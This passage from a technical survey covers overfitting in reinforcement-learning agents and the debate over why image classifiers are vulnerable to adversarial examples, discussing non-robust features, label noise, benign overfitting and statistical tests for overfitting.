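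| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The number of levels an agent needs thus depends on both its network and the task. At 4,000 levels, the gap was about 12 points for the standard network and 2 for the deeper one. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and has to remember the rest, the IMPALA network still had a gap of 12 points at 16,000 levels, which did not close until 128,000.

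Other tasks need far fewer. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* reports that about ten starting conditions were enough for a simulated two-link pendulum, and five for a robot arm that throws a ball into a box. When the arm had five boxes and was told which one to aim for, 100 starting conditions were too few. Agents that had to uncover and identify real photographs still had a gap between training and test performance after training on 10,000 of them. More levels do not always help much. In the Zelda-like game of *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, training on four hand-made levels instead of one raised scores on new levels only marginally.

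### Overfitted agents that withstand disturbance

The Amidar results might suggest that an overfitted policy is always a fragile one. The mazes provide a counterexample.

Atari games contain little randomness, so a program can score well by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it without using the screen image. A search program called Brute did this, and at one time it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Testers therefore add randomness through sticky actions or random starts, either of which makes a memorised sequence fail. With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, usually a quarter of the time. With random starts, the agent begins from an unfamiliar position.

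Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues found that testing with sticky actions or random starts does not expose an overfitted network. Agents that failed in new mazes kept their high scores in the training mazes when the researchers added either technique or both. Training with these techniques did not prevent memorisation either. Random starts improved scores on new mazes a little, but the agents still fitted the random rewards almost perfectly.

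A policy can therefore memorise its training levels and still recover from small disturbances within them. It is not clear why the maze agents tolerated new starting points when the Amidar agent did not. One possible reason is that A3C draws its actions at random during training, so the maze agents may already have visited most of each maze.

Cobbe and colleagues found randomness more helpful. When they trained an agent on 500 CoinRun levels, replacing some of its actions with random ones during training improved its results on new levels more than any of the usual remedies for overfitting did. Weight penalties, dropout, batch normalisation (rescaling the activity within each layer) and covering random patches of the image each helped, but by less. The two studies are compatible, since randomness can narrow the gap between results on training levels and new ones without removing the agent's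 ability to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues also expected the effect of randomness to vary considerably between games.

### Scenery that tracks progress

Some of these gaps come from the agent's observations rather than its task. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, agents balancing a pole on a cart showed no overfitting when they received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but clearly overfitted when they received images of the same task.

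Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) named and isolated this fault in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the agent earns reward by moving to the right. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer, clouds and background textures, all of which change steadily as the character advances.

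A saliency map alone is weak evidence that a policy depends on what the map highlights, so the researchers also ran experiments. An agent that could see only the scoreboard, which contains the timer, reached the same training reward of 5,000 as agents that saw the whole screen. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for the standard network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA network, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The timer therefore contributes to overfitting, but most of the overfitting remained after it was removed.

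A linear model shows why training does not correct such a dependence. Let s be the true state of the game and suppose that the best action is Ps, where P is a matrix. In level θ the agent does not see s. It sees two transformed copies of it, W_c s and W_θ s. The first matrix is the same in every level, like the appearance of the character. The second is new in each level, like the scenery. Neither loses any information, because W_cᵀW_c and W_θᵀW_θ both equal the identity matrix. Now consider a policy that takes a share α of its answer from the first copy and the rest from the scenery:

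αP W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α)P W_θᵀ(W_θ s) = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps.

In this level the policy is perfect for any α, so the reward does not favor policies that ignore the scenery. In a new level θ′, the second term becomes (1 − α)P W_θᵀW_θ′ s, which is generally wrong, so only the policy with α = 1 is safe. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues proved that ordinary training from random starting weights cannot remove the scenery term, so a gap must appear. In longer tasks, their measurements suggest that the gap grows with the square root of the number of scenery inputs.

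Testing on new levels reveals a policy's reliance on scenery, because the scenery changes between levels, but it cannot reveal reliance on the position of CoinRun's coin, which is fixed.

The number of weights appears to be a poor guide to how much a policy will overfit. In one test from the same work, the agent saw only the scenery, so it could succeed only by memorising each level. The standard network memorised 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network memorised two but not five, and a larger version of it could not memorise even two, although it had the most weights of the three. Adding layers to the linear model also reduced the gap. For the Amidar agent, however, shrinking the network had helped.

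### Easier versions of Atari games

A lower score is ambiguous when the changed game is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by making games easier. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, they stopped all the cars, so the player only has to walk across the road. In Frostbite, they lined up the drifting ice blocks and held them still. In Space Invaders, they moved the player's shields one or three pixels to the right, a change people often fail to notice.

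Their change to Pong tests whether agents use the opponent's paddle as a shortcut for locating the ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents use this shortcut. In the altered game, the opponent stays still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball behaves as before, but the agent plays worse. Maps of the important pixels would not have revealed this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. Testing in ordinary Pong would not have revealed it either, because the opponent always follows the ball there.

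The researchers tested agents trained with DQN, PPO, IMPALA and two relatives of DQN, each on 200 million frames. They also recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played an altered version for 15. People improved on 13 of the 15 altered games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and noticeably worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new. IMPALA's score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15, and the other algorithms' scores fell further.

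These figures exaggerate the average effect, because Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them. On the larger set of about 30 alterations in 17 games, every type of agent still got significantly worse, but IMPALA's average remained above that of expert human players. The human players also had 15 minutes to get used to each altered game, whereas the agents could not learn during the test. An easier game may also offer fewer points to a policy that pursues something other than the game's intended goal. In Kangaroo, agents prefer punching enemies to rescuing the young kangaroo, so disabling the enemies removes their main source of reward even if they recognise everything on the screen.

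Some of the agents received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of raw pixels, which helps to separate errors of perception from errors of strategy. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but altered rules still hurt their performance considerably in most games. The most robust type, which chooses its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance in 9 of the 15 games. Sensitivity to pixels, which attacks like FGSM exploit, therefore cannot be the only reason policies fail in altered games.

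Changes outside the game can also hurt performance. In *Physical Atari* (2026), robots learned to play six games for six hours each, and the stored policies then performed worse when the researchers ran them on another robot with a slightly different body. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The policy was evidently following the ball, unlike one that relies on the opponent's paddle, but it had adapted to the exact response of one robot. Further learning on the new body improved its play.

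*JAXtari* (2026) makes such tests easier to repeat by rebuilding Atari games to run quickly on modern chips and supplying ready-made alterations, such as new colours or rules. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recoloured either the bricks in Breakout or the score display and the wall above them, changing a similar number of pixels in each case. It tested ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps. Repeated testing during training can show whether robustness rises or falls as a policy improves.

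### Testing the same agents for both faults

In *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) puts attacks and ordinary changes into one scheme. A tester runs a trained policy while a function F alters some part of the task, such as the state, the reward or the rules by which the game develops. For an altered state,

ŝₜ = F(Hₜ₋₁, sₜ),

where Hₜ₋₁ is everything that has happened so far. FGSM is one choice of F, and recolouring the bricks in Breakout is another. The scheme makes the two kinds of test easy to compare, but it leaves open whether the failures have the same cause. That requires measuring both in the same agents.

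None of the studies described here reports testing the same agents both on new levels or altered games and against adversarial attacks. Witty, Zhang, Cobbe, Song, Blüml and their colleagues did the first but did not report the second. Huang and colleagues, Kos and Song, and Lin and colleagues attacked their agents only in the games the agents had trained on. The Amidar agent may also have been easy to attack, and Huang's Pong agents may also have failed against a motionless opponent, but these experiments don't show whether the two weaknesses occur together.

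CoinRun would suit the missing experiment on whether overfitting to particular levels makes agents vulnerable to attack. The gap between the IMPALA agents' performance on training levels and on new ones shrinks from 33 points with 100 training levels to zero with an unlimited supply, while the game and the network stay the same. A researcher could attack all of these agents with the same perturbation budget, on frames from both training and new levels, and count how often the chosen action changes. If overfitting to particular levels causes the vulnerability, the attack should succeed less often as the number of training levels grows, and more often on new levels than on training levels. If near-linear responses cause it, the number of training levels should make little difference. Overfitting to particular levels could not explain any vulnerability in an agent trained on unlimited levels,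 because that agent has no gap.

So far, there is only an indirect hint that overfitting and vulnerability to adversarial examples have different causes. Dropout noticeably reduced the generalisation gap in CoinRun, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that it gave no significant protection against FGSM. If the two faults had the same cause, dropout should have helped with both. The comparison is weak, though, because one result comes from a game-playing policy and the other from image classifiers.

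## Experiments that alter the training data

Changing the training data gives better evidence about the cause of a weakness than attacking a trained classifier, because the researcher controls which patterns go with which label. If a network trained on altered data is harder or easier to attack than one trained the same way on the original data, the alteration must be the cause. The experiment still may not show how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability has the same cause.

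### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed adversarial examples to non-robust features, which they defined formally for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They rescaled each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data.

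- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. Here E is the average over the data distribution, not just over the training sample.
- It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ of every image, so that E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and the average under attack is negative.

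Suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.3 and that an attacker can shift f by 0.5 in any image. The attacker can then lower the average to −0.2, which makes a normally useful feature point to the wrong class. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, and the loss does not favour robust ones.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case in which overfitting is impossible, because the classifier's weights come from the true distribution and not from a sample. The two classes are bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and the best classifier weights the inputs by Σ⁻¹μ. For example, there might be two independent inputs, the first averaging ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second averaging ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Dividing each mean by its variance gives weights of 4 and 62.5. This classifier errs on about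 0.07% of new cases, against 2.3% for one that uses only the first input. But an attacker who can move each point by a distance of 0.2 will change almost only the second input, because its weight is so large, and the error rate rises to about 76%. Under the same attack, the classifier that uses only the first input errs on 5.5% of cases.

### Removing the non-robust features

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that mostly lacks non-robust features:

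1. They trained a robust network by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples remade against the current network.
2. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random as a starting point.
3. They adjusted the starting image by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to x. If g gives that layer's response, the adjusted image x_r minimises ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂.
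4. They gave x_r the label of x.

Each resulting image keeps the features that the robust network uses. Its other features come from the randomly chosen starting image, so they should be unrelated to the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these images with ordinary training, without adversarial examples, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

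The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, with attacks limited by the Euclidean norm. An attack with a budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 input values, changes each one by just over two of the 255 brightness steps.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
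| Ordinary, images matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The two altered data sets differ only in the network used to make them, but only one produced a robust classifier. Other network designs gave the same results, so the images do not simply encode the weights of the network that made them. Starting from random noise instead of a photograph raised the accuracy at ε = 0.5 to 29.4%. The researchers also varied the attack, using up to 2,500 gradient steps, but this never lowered the accuracy by more than another two percentage points.

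Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, point out that this result contradicts any claim that a standard part of training, such as batch normalisation or gradient descent, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. Their new network was trained in the usual way and was still fairly robust. Adversarial training still played a part, because it produced the network used to select the features.

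### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues' other data set provides the more direct test of overfitting. In it, the only useful link between an image and its label is an adversarial perturbation. For each image x they chose a target class t, then searched for

x_adv = the image within distance ε of x that minimises L(x_adv, t),

where L is the loss of an ordinary, already trained network. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. They stored x_adv with the label t. To a person, the image still shows the original object and the label looks like a mistake.

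The experiments used two kinds of target labels. With random targets, the visible content of a picture carries almost no information about its label. With shifted targets, each class gets the label of the next class in the list, so every dog is labeled "frog". The visible content then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learned only from it would call every real dog a frog and score zero on real test images.

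New networks trained on these data achieved the following accuracy on the unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

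The new network's 43.7% accuracy on the test set shows that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real, unseen photographs of the target class. If the original network had merely overfitted, it might have learned that a certain pattern of specks means "frog" because the specks happened to occur in the training photographs of frogs. An attack towards "frog" would then add specks, and a new network trained on the perturbed images would learn the same rule. The rule would not help it classify the test set, where frogs would have no more specks than other animals. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, accepts the conclusion that the features are not just quirks of one training set.

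The experiment is evidence against overfitting only in the classical sense. CIFAR-10's test images come from the same source as its training images, so a pattern found only in that source could predict the test labels as well as a real property of frogs could. Similarly, if new CoinRun levels put the coin in the same position as the training levels did, testing on them cannot distinguish a policy that seeks the coin from one that goes to that position.

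A further experiment supports the idea that adversarial examples transfer because separate networks learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer image network) to make the shifted-target data, then trained five network designs on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these data. Five designs is a small sample, but the pattern is hard to explain if the perturbations are accidents of a single network.

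*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) notes a corollary for training images that are perturbed almost invisibly towards the next class but keep their correct labels. By symmetry, a network trained on them should learn to give real images the label of the previous class about 43.7% of the time.

### Leaks, copies and bugs

The online journal Distill published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the new networks had learned from faint traces of robust features instead. This is possible when the target labels are random. For example, a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs has no correlation with the label after random relabelling, but an attack towards "cat" raises it slightly and an attack towards "dog" lowers it slightly. This creates a small correlation that a network may be able to learn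 from.

Goh measured the leak by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features alone. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, which is close to Ilyas and colleagues' figure for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%, so the leak may account for more of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a deep network could exploit robust features that a linear classifier misses. With shifted targets, the same classifier scored 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The shifted-target data set therefore gives the more reliable result, and Engstrom and colleagues say they designed it partly to exclude such leaks.

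In another reply, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network simply copies the old one, as in distillation, where one network learns from another's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the new network cannot copy the old one's weights when the two have different designs. It can copy the old one's features, but this is what they claim happens, and if those features generalised badly, the new network would too.

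The formal definition of a non-robust feature allows features that the experiments rule out. One example in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) adds a fragile feature that predicts nothing to a robust, useful one, and the sum meets the definition. Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition allows such mixtures, but the shifted-target experiment rules them out as an explanation for its results. An attack would reverse only the useless part of the mixture, so a network trained on the result would link the useful part with the wrong label.

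Nakkiran's main objection was that adversarial examples of another kind exist as well. He attacked a network f while requiring ten other networks, trained from different random weights, to keep giving the right answer. In place of the usual targeted loss he minimised

L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten networks,

where t is the target class and y the true one. The attack still fooled f on about 99% of images. He then tested whether the examples transferred to a newly trained network, and repeated the shifted-target experiment with them.

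| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after training on the examples | Real images given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, maximum norm 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned nothing useful about the target class from Nakkiran's perturbations. It learned from the visible content, and so gave most real images the shifted label. Almost every image therefore has adversarial examples of both kinds nearby, and the attack method determines which kind a researcher finds. Nakkiran describes his perturbations as carrying no features, which may be a slight overstatement. The extra term in his loss strengthens whatever makes the ten networks recognise the true class, so the perturbations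 may contain useful features of that class. This would also make the shifted labels easier to learn.

Nakkiran also built a task in which overfitting alone causes adversarial examples. The images are CIFAR-sized and all white (+1) or all black (−1), plus random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 could then flip its classification of almost every test image. A network stopped after one pass through the data was robust. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to assign different labels to images that differ only in their noise, which makes it extremely sensitive to tiny changes.

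Engstrom and colleagues agreed that overfitting and other faults can produce adversarial examples, and said they had never meant to deny it. They claimed that fixing those faults would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer, since his examples did not transfer and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

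### Features that only some training methods use

If non-robust features are real properties of the images, one might expect other ways of learning from images to pick them up too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three methods that learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of a picture similarly, masked-image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. The researchers built robust and non-robust data sets using Ilyas and colleagues' methods, then trained a network on each data set with each of the three learning methods. They fitted a linear classifier to the representations each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary images.

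On CIFAR-10, the robust images kept at least 0.791 of the ordinary accuracy with all four training methods, including supervised learning. The non-robust images did much better with supervised learning than with the other three, where the ratio fell as low as 0.307. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

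Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method. The transfer results support this, because what separate networks share depends heavily on how they were trained. The low ratio is harder to interpret. In a non-robust image made from another photograph, the visible content comes from the wrong picture and the useful pattern is faint. A method that never sees labels is unlikely to keep a faint pattern, even one that predicts the label well. The low ratio therefore does not invalidate the 43.7% figure, but it does show that predicting labels on new images is a weaker criterion for a "real" feature than the term suggests.

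Li and colleagues also questioned how much robustness a network gains from training on the robust data set. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, a supervised network trained on such data kept 18.9% accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, close to Ilyas and colleagues' 21.85%. With a maximum-norm budget of 4/255, accuracy in one comparison was 12.4%, but a lower figure is expected because that budget allows a Euclidean change of up to 0.87. Networks that learned without labels from robust data had almost no robustness, with 0.2% accuracy in one contrastive test. Li and colleagues infer that removing fragile features from the data is not enough and that part of the vulnerability comes from the model. They add that the choice of data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images) greatly affects such results, which may explain why an earlier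 test by Tsilivis, Su and Kempe found no robustness even with supervised learning. Gorton and Lewis also look for the cause inside the network, in superposition.

### When a network memorises wrong labels

Nakkiran's black and white squares suggest another experiment, corrupting some of the labels while leaving the images unchanged. Large networks can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still classify new images well. Theorists call this benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that it can leave a network highly vulnerable to attack.

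Suppose that the data contain k small regions, each a ball of radius ρ in the chosen norm. Each region lies within a single true class and holds at least a share c₂/k of the data, and together they hold a share c₁. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ (k / (η c₂)) · ln(k / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier that fits every training label has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at a budget of 2ρ. The theorem makes no assumption about the type of classifier.

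A calculation for a single region shows why. If 5% of 50,000 training examples have wrong labels, a region that holds 0.1% of the data contains on average 50 training examples, 2.5 of them with wrong labels. The chance that a given example both falls in the region and has a wrong label is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. The chance that none of the 50,000 does is (1 − 0.00005)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that the region contains at least one wrong label is about 92%.

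A mislabelled training image makes the whole region vulnerable only if the classifier has fitted the wrong label, so that it misclassifies that exact image, and every image in the region lies within the perturbation budget of it. An attacker can then turn any new image from the region into the mislabelled one. If the region is wider than the budget, the argument covers only the images within the budget of the mislabelled one.

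With 500 separate regions of this size, which together hold half the data, about 459 would contain a wrong label. The theorem guarantees a wrong label in all 500, so it requires more data, about 184,000 examples for 95% confidence.

Fitting mislabelled training points need not reduce a classifier's ordinary accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier that is wrong only at those points. A new image almost never coincides with one of them, so the test error is practically zero. These errors are much like the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues imagined, but here the mislabelled data explain why they exist.

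### Tests on digits and photographs

Sanyal and colleagues first tested a small task, with 4,000 training images made by adding random pixel noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They reversed a share of the labels. When the noise was weak, the images of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not memorise which ones had wrong labels. It misclassified some training images, but its adversarial error was low. With stronger noise, the network could tell the images apart and fitted every label, and its adversarial error rose steeply.

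They also followed one network through training. By step 20, it had learned to separate the correctly labelled digits but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. The attack produced far fewer adversarial examples at that point than at step 160, when the network had fitted all the wrong labels. Most of the later adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's last hidden layer. This pattern matches the mechanism in the proof more closely than an error rate alone could.

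The researchers gave random labels to a varying share of the training digits in the full MNIST set. As that share grew, adversarial error rose sharply, while error on unaltered digits rose much more slowly. The conference version of the paper, *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021), reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10 for three common network designs. For DenseNet121, one of these designs, adversarial error reached 80% at about 70% label noise when the perturbation budget was 0.001, but at only about 10% label noise when the budget was 0.004.

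MNIST and CIFAR-10 already contain some wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found examples by inspecting the training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong. Ordinary networks had fitted all of these labels. In a related test, they randomised 15% of MNIST's labels, and an adversarially trained network then misclassified 997 training digits, 994 of them from the randomised group. They take this as evidence that robust training avoids memorising some of the noise. But if the 15% refers to all 60,000 training digits, 9,000 labels were randomised, so the network must still have fitted most of the wrong ones.

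They also identify a cause besides memorised labels, proving that for some tasks adversarial error depends on the kind of rule a learner can represent. In their example, the inputs are numbers close to integers, and the label depends on certain binary digits of the nearest integer. A learner limited to rules about binary digits cannot fit the wrong labels, and it makes no errors on new data, attacked or not. A learner that can mark off arbitrary intervals can fit every wrong label without losing ordinary accuracy, but its adversarial error is then at least 10%.

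In a related experiment, researchers varied the detail of the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes that form broader groups, without making any label wrong. They trained one network on the broad groups and another on the 100 classes, then added up the second network's scores within each group. The second network had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation limit tested. Wrong labels cannot easily explain this difference, since both networks learned from the same photographs. The more detailed labels probably helped the second network learn better features.

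### A theorem without special regions

It is not obvious that real images fall into dense, single-class balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed this assumption. Choose any bounded (and closed) part C of the space of images, let μ(C) be the share of the data inside it, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

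m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) · ln(2N / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4 at budget ρ.

The result is more general but requires enormous data sets, because N, the number of training examples needed, grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering the space of images would take at least 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples, whereas the experiments show the effect with 50,000. No proof can close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show that, for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can fit a number of noisy labels that grows exponentially with the dimension and still be robust almost everywhere.

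So the strong effect in practice must depend on the structure of real images, on how networks fit wrong labels, or on both. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the network's role with data that lie along a line in a plane. One classifier could give the wrong label only within a tiny interval around each mislabelled point, leaving its neighbours safe. Another changes its answer inside a T-shaped region, which is narrow where it meets the line and broad just above it. This second classifier makes no more errors on unperturbed data than the first, but an attacker can push many correctly classified points upwards into the crossbar. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, but do not show, that real networks behave in a similar way.

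They also compared human labelling mistakes with uniformly random ones, using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each label is the majority choice of three human annotators. About 9% of these labels are wrong on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. They trained some networks to fit every one of these labels, and others to fit labels with the same share of random mistakes. The random mistakes reduced robustness more on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

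Paleka and Sanyal argue that human labelling errors harm robustness less than random ones because people mostly mislabel unusual images. On CIFAR-10, the images that annotators got wrong had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of training. An unusual image has few others near it, so a wrong label there leaves few images open to attack, while a random mistake often lands on a typical image with many neighbours. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that random mistakes are almost as harmful as ones an attacker places deliberately, if the random case has twice the perturbation budget and somewhat more training data.

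### How much each cause can explain

The robust data set gives the closest available estimate of how much non-robust features contribute to adversarial vulnerability. At a Euclidean budget of 0.25, training on the modified images raised accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, while adversarial training on the original images raised it to 82.5%. Modifying the data therefore achieved about 56% of the improvement from adversarial training, and about 31% at a budget of 0.5. These estimates are rough because the procedure removes non-robust features only approximately and may alter the images in other ways. The 43.7% accuracy from shifted targets measures how much a network can learn from the perturbations, not how many attacks depend on them.

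Memorised wrong labels explain nearly all the vulnerability in Nakkiran's squares experiment, and much of the increase in vulnerability when researchers add random label noise to MNIST or CIFAR-10. They probably explain little of the vulnerability of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Such a network, trained on the original labels, already has 0% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 0.5, and a similar network that memorises human mistakes in 9% of the labels is hardly any more vulnerable.

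These shares do not have to add up to 100%, because an image can be vulnerable for more than one reason. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on about 99% of images without the features that PGD exploits, so removing one cause may leave an image just as easy to misclassify. His CIFAR-10 examples depend on the particular network, but they do not show whether that network overfitted its training images or kept some of the sensitivity that Bubeck and colleagues proved for networks with random weights.

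## Statistical theory and a test for overfitting

Adversarial examples can also help to detect overfitting, though not through the error rate they cause. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) uses them in a statistical test for overfitting, in the classical sense, to training or test images.

The main concern was overfitting to test sets. For years researchers have compared models on the same public test images and published the best scorers, so the winning designs may be overfitted to those images. A fresh test set from exactly the same source would reveal this, but researchers seldom have one. The new test for overfitting needs only the model and the original images.

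### Two estimates of one error rate

Take m images X₁, …, Xₘ with correct labels Y₁, …, Yₘ and a classifier f. The ordinary estimate of the error rate is the share of these images that f gets wrong. The second estimate uses altered images, which a generator g makes from the originals under three conditions:

- The correct label stays the same.
- If f already misclassifies an image, g leaves it alone.
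- The altered image is as likely to occur in the data as the original.

An attack adds errors, so the second estimate gives each error a weight h to compensate. The weight of an image is the ratio between how often it occurs in the original data and how often it occurs after g has moved images around. The two estimates are

R = (1/m) Σ [f(Xᵢ) ≠ Yᵢ]

R_g = (1/m) Σ [f(g(Xᵢ)) ≠ Yᵢ] · h(g(Xᵢ)),

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not.

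For example, suppose that four slightly shifted versions of a photograph are equally likely. The classifier gets three right and one wrong, and g maps the three onto the fourth. This makes the misclassified version four times as common, so its weight is 1/4. If one of the four original versions is sampled at random, the ordinary error estimate is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, while the weighted estimate is always 1/4. Both therefore average 1/4. But if training has fitted the classifier to the sampled version, the classifier gets that version right, so the ordinary estimate is 0 while the weighted estimate is still 1/4.

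A clear difference between the two estimates is therefore evidence that the model depends on the sample, since vulnerability to attack does not produce such a difference by itself. In a simulation where Werpachowski and colleagues knew all the probabilities, the raw error rate under attack varied a lot with the strength of the attack, whether or not the classifier had trained on the test data. The weighted estimate for a classifier that had not trained on the test data stayed at the ordinary error rate at every attack strength.

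To decide whether a difference is too large for chance, the pairwise test computes for each image

Tᵢ = [f(g(Xᵢ)) ≠ Yᵢ] · h(g(Xᵢ)) − [f(Xᵢ) ≠ Yᵢ].

If the model and the images are independent, Tᵢ is zero on average. The test rejects independence, with p-value δ, when the size of the average exceeds

√(2s² ln(3/δ) / m) + 3U ln(3/δ) / m,

where s² is the variance of the Tᵢ and U is the width of the range they can take. Working image by image makes the test more sensitive than a separate margin of error for each estimate would, because the two terms for one image tend to rise and fall together.

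### Results on ImageNet

The weights are hard to calculate for FGSM perturbations because nobody knows how likely a perturbed photograph is to occur naturally, so the researchers shifted each picture by up to five pixels in each direction. Among the 120 possible shifts, g picks the one that makes the network misclassify the picture with the highest confidence. One shift changed VGG16's classification of an image from "weighing machine" to "toaster" (VGG16 is a standard image classifier). A shifted photograph should be about as likely as the original if nobody centred the pictures when collecting them. This condition rules out MNIST and CIFAR-10. The weight of a misclassified image is then 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of neighbouring images that g moves onto it.

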